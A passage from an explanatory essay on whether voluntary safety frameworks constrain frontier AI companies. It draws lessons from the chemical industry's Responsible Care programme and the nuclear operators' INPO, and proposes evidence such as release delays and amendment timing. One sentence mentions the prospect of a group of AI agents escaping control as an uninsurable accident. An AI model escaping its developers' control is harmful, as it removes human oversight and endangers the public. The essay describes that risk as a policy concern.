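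In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox followed 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They could do this because US law required plants to report their toxic emissions, whether or not the owner belonged to the programme. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, estimated what a plant of a given size and type would normally emit, and measured how far each plant's emissions were above or below that estimate. Then they compared the yearly improvement of members and non-members.

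Companies that polluted more than others in their industry were more likely to be members, and King and Lenox found no evidence that members improved faster than non-members. The comparison may miss some benefit, because non-members could have copied what members learned, and emissions don't reflect everything the codes cover, such as planning for accidents. Still, people living near a plant could not have taken its owner's membership as a sign that its emissions would fall faster.

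*The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) discusses the main reasons self-regulation schemes fail. Bad performers may join to improve their image, members may adopt the rules without doing the work, and companies that stay out can still benefit from the industry's better reputation. King and Lenox add that a shared code can hide careless companies by making them look like careful ones.

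The chemical industry responded to its critics by replacing its old codes with a new management system and adding a mandatory security programme with third-party verification, according to an industry representative in The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). The critics had asked for very similar changes, and Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* describes their research as directly helping to improve the programme.

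### The nuclear operators' institute

Self-regulation worked better for American nuclear utilities. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which sends teams of experienced operators to inspect each plant. A consultant quoted in E&E News' *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* says its oversight goes well beyond the regulator's. In *Hostages of Each Other*, the main scholarly study of the institute, Rees treats it as a surprising success. The title refers to the utilities' dependence on one another, since an accident at the worst plant could turn the public against all of them.

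INPO gives plants confidential numerical grades that affect what utilities pay for insurance, according to slides by James Ellis, a former head of the institute. Devanney, a critic of nuclear regulation, says that American plants in effect insure one another against a major accident and that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. Owners can therefore lose money through another owner's carelessness, which gives them a good reason to want strict inspections.

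The institute can also rely on a regulator. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (1991), a review by Congress's audit office, found that INPO had no legal authority over utilities and that the industry had not set it up to replace the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses plants and can fine them. But INPO could tell the commission what it had found. King and Lenox report that it did so twice, and that the commission ordered a shutdown in one case. A utility that ignored a confidential warning from its peers therefore risked losing permission to run the plant.

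No one can say how much of the improvement in nuclear safety was due to INPO. All the utilities joined, so there are no non-members for comparison, and the regulator tightened its own rules after the same accident. Claims Journal (2010) reported that when a White House commission considered a similar body for offshore drilling in 2010, the commission's co-chairman wanted that body in addition to strong federal regulation.

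### What carries over to AI

| | Responsible Care in the 1990s | INPO | Frontier AI in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the target | Each company | The institute | Each company |
| Who checks | The company itself | Inspectors from the industry | The company, with outside evaluators at some developers |
| Cost of failing | Embarrassment | Dearer insurance, and possible action by the regulator | Embarrassment, modest fines in California, larger ones in the EU |
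| Comparable data on results | Yes, by law | Yes | Very little |

Frontier AI currently looks more like the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme. The White House accord would add outside auditors, which Responsible Care lacked, but it has no penalty for breaking it. Duball reports that participants called the accord "morally binding", which was also true of the chemical industry's codes.

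AI developers would find it hard to copy some of what made INPO work. Utilities in 1979 mostly served separate territories, so they could tell each other about a faulty valve without losing customers. AI developers compete for the same customers, and a description of a fault may reveal how a model works. Reactors also change slowly enough for an inspector to learn what a good one looks like.

Mutual insurance would be easier to adapt. If six developers agreed to share the damage from any member's accident equally, a $6 billion accident would cost each of them $1 billion. Every member would therefore want to inspect the others and refuse cover to a reckless one. Small firms might not be able to afford this, and no insurer knows how to price an escape by a group of AI agents. But developers would have to take one another's safety much more seriously than they do when a rival's failure mostly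 brings them new customers.

Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, describes talks between Anthropic, Google and OpenAI about a different approach, a standards body that would test advanced models before deployment. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had proposed a body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American stockbrokers. That authority can fine its members and expel them from the business, most brokers must belong to it by law, and a government agency supervises it. An AI body without these features would have little in common with it.

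### For and against self-regulation

Supporters of frameworks can point to what companies have learned by writing and following them. Companies had to work out how to test whether a model could help a novice make a weapon, and how to block dangerous requests without also blocking chemistry students' legitimate questions. No government agency knew how to do this in 2023. A deadline in a company's own policy gave its engineers a reason to finish the work.

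A written rule can also help employees who favour caution. A safety researcher who wants to delay a launch is in a stronger position if she can quote a policy that the chief executive signed. But someone needs the authority to enforce the rule, and Stelling and colleagues found that only Anthropic described an executive risk officer in any detail.

The best argument for frameworks is their influence on law. Williams and Freund write that frameworks served as a foundation for the rules in California, New York and the European Union. Breaking a promise that was purely voluntary in 2023 can now lead to a fine. Frameworks would have given legislators a model even if they had changed no company's behaviour directly.

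Critics reply that the laws inherited the frameworks' main weakness, since each company still writes most of the standard it has to meet. They also suspect that voluntary promises delay stricter laws by persuading politicians that somebody is already dealing with the problem. This is plausible but hard to prove, because nobody knows which laws would have passed without the frameworks. California enacted SB 53 only two years after the first framework appeared, which is quick for legislation. Washington, where companies have made the most prominent pledges, still has no general law, but Congress might not have passed one anyway.

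The other main criticism, that companies weaken their frameworks when following them becomes costly, has better support. In a passage Gallagher quotes, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard their scaling policies "once they become inconvenient". They reasoned that investors who pay for billion-dollar training runs won't tolerate a promise that threatens their returns. Within two years, the four leading American developers had weakened their promises to pause.

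The evidence so far suggests that frameworks have had a modest effect. They have got companies to publish plans and, at least once, to build safeguards earlier than they might have. There is no public case in which a framework clearly held a company back, to its serious disadvantage, while an equally advanced rival carried on. Williams and Freund argue that it is better for a company to be honest about such limits than to leave in place a promise it won't follow. That is fair to the company, but it leaves the public without the protection the promise seemed to offer.

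### What would settle the question

Release dates would be the most useful evidence. Each company could give an auditor a model's planned release date before starting safety tests, and publish that date once the model is out. If five of 20 models do badly in their tests, and the company delays four of those five but only one of the other 15, the results are clearly affecting its decisions. If it delays about a quarter of each group, other factors are determining the schedule. To show that the framework matters, and not just the tests, the auditor would also need to compare the delays with what the framework required.

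The timing of amendments would help show whether a company changed its thresholds because the science improved or because the old ones became inconvenient. Revisions based on better science should come regardless of how close a model is to a threshold, and some should make the thresholds stricter. If most of the weaker versions appear within weeks of a model approaching the old threshold, better science is unlikely to be the only reason. Outsiders would need the dates of internal tests to check this.

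Regulators could also repeat King and Lenox's study if every large developer had to report the same kinds of incident, whether or not it had signed a pledge. Researchers could then see whether incidents per million hours of agents' work fell faster at companies that adopted a stricter framework. Companies that report honestly would look worse at first, so an auditor would have to check the counts.

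Some evidence will arrive soon. Under the timetable that Stan reports, the six companies in the White House accord must hire auditors by the end of December. This requires little sacrifice, so it will be weak evidence that the frameworks change behaviour. The evidence would be much stronger if one of the companies let its auditor publish a finding that delayed a product, or if a new board committee forced a chief executive to fix a fault before a launch. Anthropic's decision in January on whether to extend its training delay will show whether it is willing to fall behind, but will show little about the strength of its framework.

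A change of leadership would be an even better test. Nobody can easily tell whether Anthropic or OpenAI is following a rule or the views of the people who wrote it. If a new chief executive with less interest in safety kept to an expensive threshold because the framework required it, that would be strong evidence that the framework itself changes behaviour.
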